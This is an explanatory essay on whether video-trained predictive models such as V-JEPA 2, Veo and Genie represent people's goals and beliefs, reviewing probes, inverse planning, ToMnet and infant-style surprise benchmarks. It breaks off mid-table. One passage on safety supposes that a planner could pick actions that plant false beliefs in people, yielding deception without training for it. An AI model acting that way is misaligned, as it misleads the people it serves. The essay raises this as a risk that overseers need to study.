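# Do video-trained predictive models represent other agents' intentions, and why it matters for safety

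## What the models are and what it means to represent an intention

A predictive video model is an AI system that learns mainly by predicting missing or future parts of video. Some predict pixels, the coloured dots that make up the picture, while others predict features, the numbers that a neural network computes internally from its input. Many are also world models, which predict how a situation will develop, often given the actions that an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) might take. Companies use predictive video models to make film clips, simulate places where other AI systems can practise, and control robot arms.

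Much of the footage shows people doing things on purpose. Someone watching a stranger cross a kitchen to fetch a cup sees that purpose and can usually guess what comes next. A model trained on the same footage might learn to represent the purpose, or it might learn only how bodies tend to move in kitchens. The two are hard to tell apart because either would give decent predictions most of the time.

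### Three kinds of model

The cleanest test case is a model that has learned from images and video without any text. One such model is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which predicts features. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, including many YouTube tutorials and clips of human actions, plus a million still images.

Training cuts each clip into small blocks, 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into features. A second network, the predictor, receives those features along with markers for the positions of the gaps, and estimates the features that belong there. The target comes from a slow-moving copy of the encoder, which processes the complete clip. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, a paper on the model's successor, give the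 error in a form that simplifies to:

error = average over hidden blocks i of ‖ P(E(x), m)ᵢ − Ē(y)ᵢ ‖₁

Here x is the clip with gaps, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor and m is the position markers. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target numbers. An encoder that gave the same output for every clip would bring this error to zero and learn nothing. To prevent that, training holds the target fixed at each step and updates the copy as a running average of the encoder's weights.

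This objective has no term for people or purposes. Because the error is computed on features, the model can drop unpredictable detail, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The features need to encode a hand's destination only to the extent that it helps the model fill gaps. The encoder also receives visible blocks from the whole clip, including later moments, so the predictor may be filling in the middle of a reach whose end is visible. That is easier than forecasting, and a model could do it well without representing where the hand was headed.

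Video generators produce the picture itself. Google's Veo 3.1 takes a text description, with or without images, and returns a clip with sound. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes the method, and Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 documentation for the Lite version of Veo 3.1. Separate networks compress video and sound into lists of numbers called latents. Training adds noise to the latents, and another network learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and applies that network repeatedly. Google gives no formula for the training error, but diffusion models like this one usually minimise the squared difference between the added noise and the network's estimate of it.

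Google trained Veo on video clips with text captions, which it produced with the help of its Gemini models. A caption such as "a man reaches for his cup" states the man's goal, so when Veo generates a purposeful reach, the purpose may have come from the captions rather than the footage. According to its product page, Google's *Gemini Omni* replaces Veo 3.1 in the Gemini app, and in November *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a version that makes 15-second clips. But the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) does not disclose a training objective, so Veo is the better-documented example.

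Google DeepMind's Genie is an interactive, action-conditioned model, which takes an action as input and predicts the result. The current version is Genie 4. Gangwar (2026) reported its announcement on 28 October in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. A user sets the scene with text or an image, then moves through it and changes it with live prompts while the model generates picture and sound. The overview page for Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives no training objective, although the first Genie came with a full description.

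Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained that model on 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It has three parts:

- A tokenizer turns each frame into a grid of discrete codes.
- A latent action model compares the frames so far with the next frame and sums up the change in one of just eight action codes. During training a decoder has to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and that one code, which pushes the code to carry the most important change.
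- A dynamics model takes the earlier frames' codes and the action codes, and predicts the codes of the next frame. Its error is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gave high probability to the codes that in fact occurred.

During play, the user picks the action code and the latent action model is no longer used. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, a 2026 overview, summarizes the generating step as zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ), where the next state zₜ₊₁ is a function of the present state zₜ and an action code aₜ. The action code need not match any physical movement.

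The model does not need to infer the intentions of the character the user controls, because it receives that character's actions as input. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) note in *Genie 3* that their system has no access to the goal of the agent acting inside it and simulates only what follows from the agent's actions. The model receives no such input for other characters, such as a guard or a passer-by, so it has to predict what they will do next from what has already happened.

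### Goal, intention and belief

Suppose a woman leaves her cup beside the kettle and goes to answer the door. While she is away, her flatmate moves the cup to the table. The woman comes back and reaches towards the kettle.

Her goal is the outcome her behaviour aims at, which is to have the cup in her hand. Her intention is the goal she has settled on together with her plan for reaching it, which is to pick up the cup from beside the kettle. Her belief is what she takes to be true, in this case that the cup is still where she left it, and it is false. When she reaches for the cup and finds nothing, she will look around, see it on the table and walk over. Her belief and plan will have changed, but her goal will be the same.

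When she walks back in, a predictor that represented only her goal and the cup's real position would predict that she goes to the table. One that also represented her belief would predict that she reaches towards the kettle, but so would a predictor with only the rule that hands return to where they last put something down. Psychologists use this kind of scene in the false-belief test, which checks whether an observer expects someone to act on a mistaken belief, and much of the work in designing one goes into ruling out such rules.

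To get her belief right, a model also has to retain what she saw before she left and register that she missed the move. Bruce and colleagues trained the first Genie on sequences of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. The longest training clips for V-JEPA 2 lasted about 16 seconds, and Genie 3's visual memory reached back about a minute. If the woman talks at the door for five minutes, the cup's old position lies outside all of these windows, and a wrong forecast would be weak evidence about whether the model can represent beliefs over shorter spans.

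### Four things the claim can mean

"The model represents her intention" can mean at least four things, and they call for increasingly demanding evidence:

1. Researchers can read the intention out of the model's features with a probe.
2. The readout survives changes of appearance and path.
3. The model's own predictions depend on the information.
4. A planner, the part of a system that picks actions by comparing their predicted results, can use it.

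A probe is a small classifier trained on the features of a network that is no longer being trained itself. To test whether a goal can be read from those features, researchers could take clips of people reaching for objects, cut each clip before the hand arrives, and label it with the object the person was reaching for. They would then train the probe on some of the clips and test it on the rest. The probe should beat chance. To show that the features add something to simple geometry, it should also beat the same probe trained on cruder input, such as the position and speed of the hand. Assran and colleagues use similar probes to identify actions from V-JEPA 2's features, including the action a cook is about to take.

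A probe can identify a goal correctly by using cues that merely tend to accompany it, such as a kettle near a mug or a person bending down to a low shelf. To test for this, researchers need to break the link between cue and goal. They could train the probe on straight reaches by some people in some kitchens, then test it on new people, new camera angles and reaches that go around an obstacle. The test should also include clips in which the cup and a glass have swapped places, so that the same arm movement serves a different goal. If the claim is about intentions and not just goals, the probe also has to distinguish between two plans for getting the same cup.

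Even if a probe passes all of these tests, the model may not use the information when it predicts. The probe learned from labels that the model never had, so its success shows that the person's goal can be calculated from the features, but not that the predictor calculates it. A large enough classifier could often identify the goal from raw pixels alone, and nobody would conclude that pixels represent intentions. The standard probe for V-JEPA 2 has four transformer layers, which may well be enough to work out the goal from the positions of the hand and cup.

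A second reason for caution is specific to this family of models. Mur-Labadia and colleagues explain that the measures that stop the encoder from giving one constant output also encourage features that preserve information about the input. The features would then contain cues to a person's goal even if those cues never improved a prediction about that person.

Showing that a model uses information about a person's goal requires an intervention. Researchers could find the direction in the features that separates "reaching for the cup" from "reaching for the glass", shift the features along it while leaving everything else unchanged, and let the model predict. If the predicted hand now ends up at the glass, and an equally large shift in a random direction has no such effect, the prediction depends on that information. For generators whose features are not public, researchers can instead change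 only an early clue to the goal, such as which vessel the person had just filled, and check whether the later frames change to match. This test is weaker because a direct association between clue and movement would give the same result.

Failed probes also need careful interpretation. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues used a single-layer probe on V-JEPA 2's features to label the regions of an image, it scored 22.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap. They then applied the training error to visible blocks as well as hidden ones, and the score rose to 33.9. Accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8% to 62.5%, but further changes to the training recovered most of the loss. What a probe can extract therefore depends heavily on training details that have nothing to do with people. The original features were also good enough to guide a robot arm to grasp a cup, which suggests that they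 already contained some of the local detail in a form that a simple probe could not extract.

The fourth claim adds the system's own actions. A planner needs to compare the futures that different actions would lead to, such as whether a woman reaching for a cup will stop if the robot hands it to her. To test the claim, researchers would need a task in which the best action depends on what someone else wants. They would then compare the planner's choices when the goal information is intact and when they have removed it. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes robot actions as input, already plans arm movements, but its published tests involved cups and boxes and no second agent. A planner could also use goal information that the video model's predictions ignore, because an engineer could feed a probe's output straight into the planner. The more interesting case is when nobody has built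 that connection and the predictions themselves carry the information.

### A public claim to test

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's December 2024 announcement of the model, lists "the ability to model and thus predict the behavior of other agents" among the model's emergent capabilities. The evidence given is a set of short demonstration clips in which characters respond to the player. But a creature that turns and charges may do so because the model represents the creature's goal, or because creatures in games generally charge at players, and a demonstration cannot show which explanation is correct.

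Google DeepMind has been more cautious since. It lists accurate modelling of complex interactions among several independent agents as an open research challenge for both Genie 3 and Genie 4. This does not contradict the 2024 statement, since a model might handle one character convincingly and still fail with a crowd, but the statement remains a hypothesis. One test would be to let a simulated guard see an object go into one box, move the object to another box while the guard is away, and record which box the guard opens. Genie 4 would be poorly suited to this test because Google DeepMind describes Gemini models supplying reasoning behind the simulation, so a correct result could reflect learning from text as much as from video.

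Each of the four claims has different consequences for safety. A robot whose model only extrapolates movement will misjudge people when they are mistaken, such as a pedestrian who steps out because she has not seen the vehicle. If other agents' goals and beliefs can be read from a model's features, overseers can monitor them. If the model's predictions depend on those goals and beliefs, and a planner can use the predictions, the system can help people better, but it can also choose an action because it will give someone a false belief. This could happen without anyone training the system to deceive, if a false belief led to a result the planner scored highly. These consequences already matter in practice because Google DeepMind's plans for Genie 4 include simulations for robots and worlds where agents learn new skills. The behavior of the simulated people in those worlds will shape what the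 agents learn to expect from real people.

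## Why predicting behaviour can teach a model about goals

People's actions depend on their goals, so a model that can infer the likely goal from the footage so far has a better basis for predicting the next movement. This is a reason to expect models like V-JEPA 2 and the first Genie to represent goals, even though their training objectives don't refer to them.

### The argument from prediction

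Suppose a person's next action depends on a goal g that the camera cannot show. The model has only the past, meaning the movements so far and the layout of the room. The best possible prediction averages over the goals the person might have, and weights each by its probability given the past:

p(next | past) = Σ_g p(next | g, past) · p(g | past)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(g | past) ∝ p(past | g) · p(g)

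Here p(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any movement, and p(past | g) is the probability of the observed movements if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weight by their total makes the weights add up to one.

In a simple example, a person's hand is above a table, with a cup on the left and a book on the right. At first, she is equally likely to want either one. Because reaches curve and people hesitate, a movement towards the cup has probability 0.8 if she wants the cup and 0.4 if she wants the book. We assume that, given her goal, each movement is independent of the others.

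Three movements towards the cup have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the goal is the cup and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it is the book. The equal priors cancel, so the probability that the goal is the cup is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.064) = 0.889. The probability that the next movement is towards the cup is therefore 0.889 × 0.8 + 0.111 × 0.4 = 0.756.

| Movements so far, all towards the cup | Probability that the cup is the goal | Probability that the next movement is towards the cup |
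|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.756 |

A model that ignored the history would output 0.6 every time and have a higher error. Training lowers the error, so it favours a network that computes something equivalent to the middle column.

In small, controlled cases, networks do acquire such a column. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol produced by hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each move. They then fitted a linear map from the networks' internal activity to the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The map recovered those probabilities closely, even where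 they form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a "belief state", but it is the predictor's own uncertainty about the process, not what a person in a scene believes.

Their processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, so they were much simpler than a kitchen scene. In a closer case, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the actions of simulated agents, without being given the agents' goals, came to encode those goals (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025).

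### What a table of counts can do

But a model can produce the last column of the table without computing the middle one. It could use a lookup table that lists, for each count of movements towards the cup and away from it, how often the next movement went towards the cup in past footage. Histories of up to three movements need only ten rows. The row for three towards and none away would contain 0.756, and the row for two towards and one away would contain 0.629, as the formula requires. Nobody would call this lookup table a representation of what the person wants, yet its error is as low as any model's can be.

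Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models long strings of symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. Qwen3.5-9B, the model they report in most detail, was typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last four or so symbols. Accuracy therefore could not settle how the model made its predictions, so they examined its internal activity. Linear probes recovered the hidden-state probabilities well. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that the probes read with the values for an unrelated set of probabilities, the model's predictions became much worse. This is good evidence that these language models track a hidden state when reading symbols, but it does not show that video-trained models do the same.

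A model can predict accurately without learning the law behind what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted planetary orbits accurately, including for solar systems it had not seen. When researchers tested which forces it had learned, they recovered a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

The two accounts of the hand lead to different predictions if someone swaps the cup and the book after the third movement, in full view of the person reaching. A model that has inferred the goal still gives a probability of 0.889 that it is the cup, so it gives 0.756 to a movement to the right, where the cup now is. A table that counts leftward movements gives 0.756 to a movement to the left, where the book now is. Developmental psychologists use the same kind of swap with infants.

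A table that counts movements towards the cup, wherever the cup is, will still pass the swap test. It tracks objects, which is part of representing a goal, but it doesn't represent routes. If a barrier stands in front of the cup, so that the sensible route begins with a movement away from the cup, the table will count that movement as evidence for the book.

### What tips a model towards goals

Whether a network learns something like a goal or something like a table depends on what its training rewards. How far ahead it has to predict is one influence, because goals show up more clearly in outcomes than in single movements. In the example, taking the first three movements into account improves the forecast of the fourth by only about 0.08 bits on average, compared with always answering 0.6. (One bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss.) If the task is to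 predict which object the hand ends up holding, and people always get what they reach for, the same three movements improve the forecast by about 0.5 bits. A long enough table could produce the same improvement, so predicting further ahead makes information about goals more useful but doesn't determine how a model stores it.

Training a model to predict one step at a time can also preserve information that matters only later. One of the processes that Shai and colleagues used emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Distances between its internal states followed the ideal observer's probabilities closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the next-symbol predictions only loosely (0.31).

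However, it had spread them across its layers, and the last layer did not hold them all. This fits with two theorems in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), which show that training a model to predict either the next step or several steps at once does not guarantee that its final internal state holds everything relevant to the future. A probe on the last layer alone could therefore miss a goal that the network tracks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes also training a network to predict its own next internal state, in order to compress that information.

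Varied training data makes it hard for a model to predict behaviour from a lookup table. On a grid of 11 by 11 squares, there are about 24 billion ways to place one agent and four different objects, before adding any walls. No network can store an answer for each, so it has to learn something that carries over from one layout to the next. This could be the agent's goal, or it could be a shortcut such as "people take the nearest thing in the direction they are facing". More footage will not remove a shortcut that nearly always works. A few thousand clips of people reaching past one thing to get another are more useful here than a million clips of people reaching for whatever is in front of them.

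Visible cues can let a model predict behaviour without inferring the person's goal. Someone about to pick up a cup usually looks at it first and shapes her hand to fit the handle. A network can predict the movement directly from her gaze, and if the gaze is always visible, the history of the reach adds almost nothing. The captions in Veo's training data and the later moments left visible in V-JEPA 2's clips have the same effect because they reveal part of what the model has to predict.

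A hand may fill a few per cent of a frame, and for a model that predicts pixels, most of the error comes from textures, shadows and camera shake. An improvement of 0.08 bits in predicting the hand is small by comparison, and a network with limited capacity may never achieve it. Models that predict features should be less affected.

But the formula above assumes that the model outputs probabilities, whereas V-JEPA 2's predictor gives a single answer, scored by its absolute difference from the target. When a number will take one of two values, the best single answer is the likelier value, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.756. In the example, the three movements towards the cup would therefore leave the best answer unchanged. History would matter only when it changed which value was likelier, as two movements away from the cup would, by lowering the probability of a movement towards it to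 0.44. Genie's cross-entropy error does reward the difference between 0.6 and 0.756, so the argument from prediction applies more directly to models like Genie than to models like V-JEPA 2, even when they learn from the same footage.

### Programming the inference by hand

Researchers can also program the inference from actions to goals directly, instead of relying on a network to learn it. This method, called inverse planning, starts from the assumption that people plan sensibly and looks for the goal that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. An early version by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used the inferred goal to predict what an agent would do in new situations or when the obstacles changed.

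Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea against human judgement. Their program starts with a planner. For each possible goal, it works out the cost of the cheapest route from every square of a maze, counting 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. It then turns costs into probabilities:

p(action | goal, layout) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the best route that begins with that action)

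A high β describes an agent that nearly always takes the best route, and a low β describes one that wanders. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, as with the cup and the book. Here the planner computes the likelihoods from the layout, whereas the values of 0.8 and 0.4 were given in the reaching example. If a wall is added, the planner can recompute the likelihoods without new footage.

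Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze that contained three lettered goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. A version of the inverse-planning program that allowed the dot to change goals correlated with their ratings at 0.97. A crude heuristic, which assumes that the dot's goal is whichever object it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. That was better than two of the three inverse-planning versions, including the one with a single fixed goal, which reached 0.82.

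Nearly all of the heuristic's serious misses came from trials in which the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it. The dot's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic's ratings for the two were about equal. It fails because, like the table that counts movements towards the cup, it ignores the routes the agent could have taken but did not.

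The narrow margin between 0.97 and 0.96 shows that average scores can hide the difference between goal inference and a one-step rule. The experiment would hardly have distinguished the two if Baker and colleagues had not built those trials on purpose. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) argues that predicting rare situations is one of the main reasons to give machines a model of minds. It also acknowledges that it is unclear how such a model, if it has to be learned from observation, makes up for a shortage of observations. In inverse planning, programmers make up for the shortage by supplying the assumption that people plan. It is not obvious that a network trained on video has any way to do so.

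The 2009 program assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so it could not represent mistaken beliefs. More recent versions infer goals and beliefs together. In the equations in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the agent updates its belief from what it observes and acts on that belief instead of on the true state. Solving them gives the combination of goal and beliefs that best explains the agent's actions. Inferring both makes actions ambiguous again. A woman who reaches towards the kettle may want the kettle, or she may want her cup and think it is there. One reach is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the program has to rely on the prior or on what she does next.

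Because people also plan badly, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) treats them as planners who search a little way ahead, act on a partial plan and then search again. Other models of human judgement, such as SIMPLE, also use inverse planning. But somebody has to supply a list of possible goals, a description of the layout and a planner that suits the agent, none of which comes with raw video.

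### A network that learned to do it

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried the alternative. Their network, ToMnet, received no planner and no equation for goals. It watched simulated agents in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares, and learned to predict them. It has three parts:

- The character network takes records of what an agent did in earlier episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists up.
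- The mental-state network does something similar for the agent's movements so far in the current episode.
- The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the grid. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, for the object it will end up taking and for the squares it will visit.

The simplest test used agents that chose their moves at random, each with its own fixed biases, such as mostly going left. The best possible prediction for such an agent depends only on how often it has made each move. Learning to predict these agents therefore led ToMnet to track those counts, and its summaries of the agents were grouped by them.

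The next agents moved through 11-by-11 grids containing walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had a favourite object, received a small penalty for every step and planned the best route. ToMnet observed an agent in one maze and then had to predict its behaviour in another with a different layout. This is a larger version of the swap test, because a record of the agent's directions would not help in a new maze. ToMnet's predictions broadly matched what the agents did. When the researchers restricted the summary of each agent to two numbers, agents with different favourites fell into separate groups, even when the network had been trained only to predict the next action.

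This result confirms the argument from prediction very directly, but the simple setting contributed a lot. The agents only walked to a favourite colour, so "goal" meant little more than "colour". ToMnet also received the position of every object and every action of the agent as clean data, whereas a video model must first find the people and objects in the picture.

The false-belief test used agents that could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around them. Each had to visit a marked square before going to its favourite object. When it reached that square, the four objects sometimes changed places. If the favourite was in the agent's view when it moved, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old spot. Otherwise, the agent behaved as though nothing had happened. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, predicted both patterns for agents that were not in its training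 data, although it tended to overestimate how much distant changes would affect them.

More surprisingly, the result was qualitatively the same when ToMnet's training had contained no such changes, so it cannot have memorised how agents respond to a swap. But it need not have represented the agent's mistaken belief. A rule such as "the next step depends on where the agent has been and on what is close to it" would give much the same predictions, and ToMnet could learn it from ordinary episodes, because these agents never react to things they cannot see. An experiment to rule this out would need a nearby change that the agent misses, perhaps because a wall blocks its view, and a distant one that it sees.

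Learning from scratch also took a lot of data. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

### When modelling beliefs helps

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs about where objects were. This training required a record of each agent's beliefs. They doubted the method would scale, because no such record exists for people, and suggested that an observer might use its own mental states as examples.

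Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, built a model on that suggestion. Their system has a planner and an observer. The planner searches a grid for a target it can see only from nearby, and its beliefs are explicit probabilities for where the target might be. The observer, adapted from ToMnet, trains on the planner's actions, targets and beliefs, then predicts where other agents are heading. To test whether the beliefs helped, the researchers trained a second observer that was identical except that it didn't predict beliefs.

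Over all test cases, learning beliefs raised the accuracy of target prediction by at most 1.9 percentage points. In many cases the agent could already see its target, so its belief was correct. When the target was out of the agent's sight, learning beliefs raised accuracy by about 7 points, from 51% to 58%. When three identical decoys stood in line with the target, the gain was 11 points with the target out of sight and nearly 13 with it in view. The overall benefit was greatest with a moderate amount of training data. With very little data, the observer could not learn beliefs well enough to use them, and with plenty, it could predict targets almost as well without them.

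The 13-point figure deserves some caution, because the largest gain came when the agent could see what it wanted. Bianco and colleagues attribute the gains to a second task steadying the learning of the first, which is a more modest claim than that the observer reasons from beliefs to intentions. The agents it watched also used the same kind of planner that produced the observer's training examples. The advantage generally shrank when the researchers reduced those agents' capacity for planning.

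Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from the argument from prediction. Beliefs are worth modelling when they differ from the facts and there is too little data to learn each such case separately. A predictive video model may well meet those conditions, since clips of people acting on a mistake are probably a small share of its footage. But it lacks the signal that produced the gain here, because nobody labels the clips with what the people in them believe, and the model has no planner of its own to learn from.

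## Tests of surprise at what agents do

Infants cannot say what they expect someone to do, so psychologists measure how long they look. In an expectation-violation test, an infant watches an event several times and then sees two new versions of it, one of which breaks a rule the infant may know. If infants tend to look longer at that version, psychologists conclude that it surprised them. The method suits predictive video models because their prediction error can stand in for looking time. Because this error comes from the model's own predictions, it can show whether those predictions depend on a person's goal, which a probe trained on the model's features cannot show.

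### From looking time to prediction error

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment tested infants with a swap like that of the cup and the book. Infants aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Infants who had noticed only the direction of the reach should have looked longer at the reach to the right, because that direction was new.

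In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether infants expect agents to move efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer when the small circle repeated the now unnecessary jump than when it went straight across. Infants who had seen the circle take an unnecessary detour from the start did not come to expect the straight path.

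To run a test like this on a model, researchers let it predict each moment of a video from the earlier ones and measure how far off it was:

surprise at time t = d(predicted content at t, actual content at t)

Here d is a distance between two sets of numbers, which may be pixels, features or positions. The researchers then take each video's average or largest error and count the pairs in which the unexpected version has the higher error. Guessing gives 50%. A score far below 50% suggests that the model's predictions follow surface similarity, which the test puts in conflict with the rule.

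### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, adapted these experiments for machines. Their videos show simple coloured shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and then a test with two possible endings. The benchmark covers five questions:

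- **Preferred object.** The agent has always gone to the same one of two objects, and the objects now swap places. The unexpected ending has it go to the other object, in the familiar place.
- **Agent-specific preference.** Either the original agent or a newcomer goes to the object that the original agent had always passed over. Only the original agent's choice should be surprising.
- **Blocked goals.** The agent goes to the object it had always passed over. This is surprising if its usual object is still within reach, but not if walls now surround it.
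- **Instrumental actions.** The agent has been using a key to remove a barrier around an object. When the barrier is missing or out of the way, it should go straight to the object, and fetching the key is surprising.
- **Efficient paths.** The agent has been going around a wall, which then disappears or moves. Repeating the old detour is surprising, unless the agent had been taking detours for no reason all along.

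Before the test, a network trains on 28,000 background episodes, all with expected endings. In one set, an agent travels to a single object anywhere on the grid. In another, an agent consistently picks one of two objects right beside it. To pass the preferred-object test, the network has to combine what these two sets show separately.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet, the network that learned to predict simulated agents. Two of them, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP processes each familiarisation frame separately, while BC-RNN reads the frames in order. The third, Video-RNN, predicts the pixels of the next frame, so it is a very small predictive video model.

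| Test (percentage of pairs correct; chance is 50) | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Agent-specific preference | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Blocked goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficient path, against the old detour | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficient path, against a detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Detour by an efficient or an inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
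| Key not needed, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Key not needed, barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key needed in one ending only | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

BC-MLP's 26.3% is the clearest example of a below-chance score. Its error was lower in nearly three quarters of the pairs when the agent returned to the familiar place, so it had learned the location the agent goes to rather than the object. The other two networks mostly predicted that the agent would move to the closer object, regardless of the preference it had shown eight times.

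A model could get the high scores with little more than the rule "agents take the shortest route to an object". That rule favours the direct path over a detour and makes a trip to the key surprising, but it doesn't help when the agent needs the key. The comparison between efficient and inefficient agents is harder, because both test videos show an agent taking a pointless detour, and a model can tell which one should be surprising only from the familiarisation trials. Video-RNN scored 50.1% on this comparison, so its near-perfect scores on efficient paths probably didn't depend on what it had seen that particular agent do.

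### Infants and networks on the same videos

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Their first experiment, with 26 infants, covered only the preferred-object and efficient-path tests. The second had six tests because it treated inefficient agents separately, and 32 of its 58 infants completed all six.

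In both experiments, the infants looked longer when the agent switched objects and when a previously efficient agent took a detour. In the larger experiment, the first effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), while the second was clearer (p = 0.008). The infants showed no reliable difference on the other four tests. In the test with a new agent, they tended to look longer at the ending that was meant to be unsurprising (p = 0.071). Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the new agent may have caught their attention, since it appeared only in that ending. Looking time can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to the rule being tested.

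The researchers then ran the three networks on the same videos. None reproduced the infants' expectation that the agent would stick to its object. The researchers put the infants' looking times and the networks' errors on a common scale, then calculated the typical difference between the infants and each network over the six tests. The difference was 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. It was 0.143 for a hypothetical model that registered no surprise in any test.

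This result reflects poorly on the networks, but it also shows the limits of using infants as a benchmark. The infants were close to indifferent on most of the tests, so a model with no expectations can resemble them. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect even previously inefficient agents to be efficient in new surroundings, but the evidence for this is weak. The infants did not look reliably longer when such an agent took a detour, and the conclusion rests on the lack of a significant difference between this test and the one with an efficient agent.

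### A closer match, with shortcuts

*Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) describes a video transformer that did better. The model, which Hein and Diepold first presented in 2022, has only about 770,000 adjustable weights. It takes the three patches that changed most in each frame and compares them with patches from earlier frames and trials. It learns to predict the next frame and the agent's next position. The position target matters because it singles out the agent from the rest of the scene during training, a signal that models like V-JEPA 2 are trained without.

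The transformer scored about 81% on the preferred-object test, where the earlier networks had done no better than chance. Its pattern of surprise was also closer to the infants', partly because of a result the benchmark counts as wrong. Its error was usually higher for a detour by an agent that had always been inefficient than for the same detour by an efficient one. Hein and Diepold point out that this is closer to the infants' behaviour than the "correct" answer is. But they think the extra error arose because the training episodes contained no inefficient agents, in which case it would reflect unfamiliarity rather than an expectation of efficiency.

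They found other shortcuts by looking at what the network predicted:

- When a new agent appeared, the network drew the old one in its place in about 28% of cases.
- In the key tests, it at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key in 47% of cases, even when the key was far away. In the training episodes, the key had always been next to the agent.
- It often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of the episode although nobody had used the key, because by then the barrier had always gone in training.

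Even the network's success on preferred objects may come from a simple rule that the agent will end up at the same object as last time. This would explain why the network did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight. It would also explain why, in 53% of cases, the patch that most affected its prediction came from the last two frames of that trial, when the agent reaches the object. A network using this rule would follow objects instead of places, as Woodward's infants did, but the rule doesn't account for effort, obstacles or alternatives.

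### Results with more built in

Later work on the benchmark has mostly moved away from raw video. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) gave their network, IRENE, a graph of each scene that lists every item's type, position, colour and shape. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) had already gone further with HBToM, an inverse-planning program that also receives the state of the grid directly.

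| Test (percentage of pairs correct; chance is 50) | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
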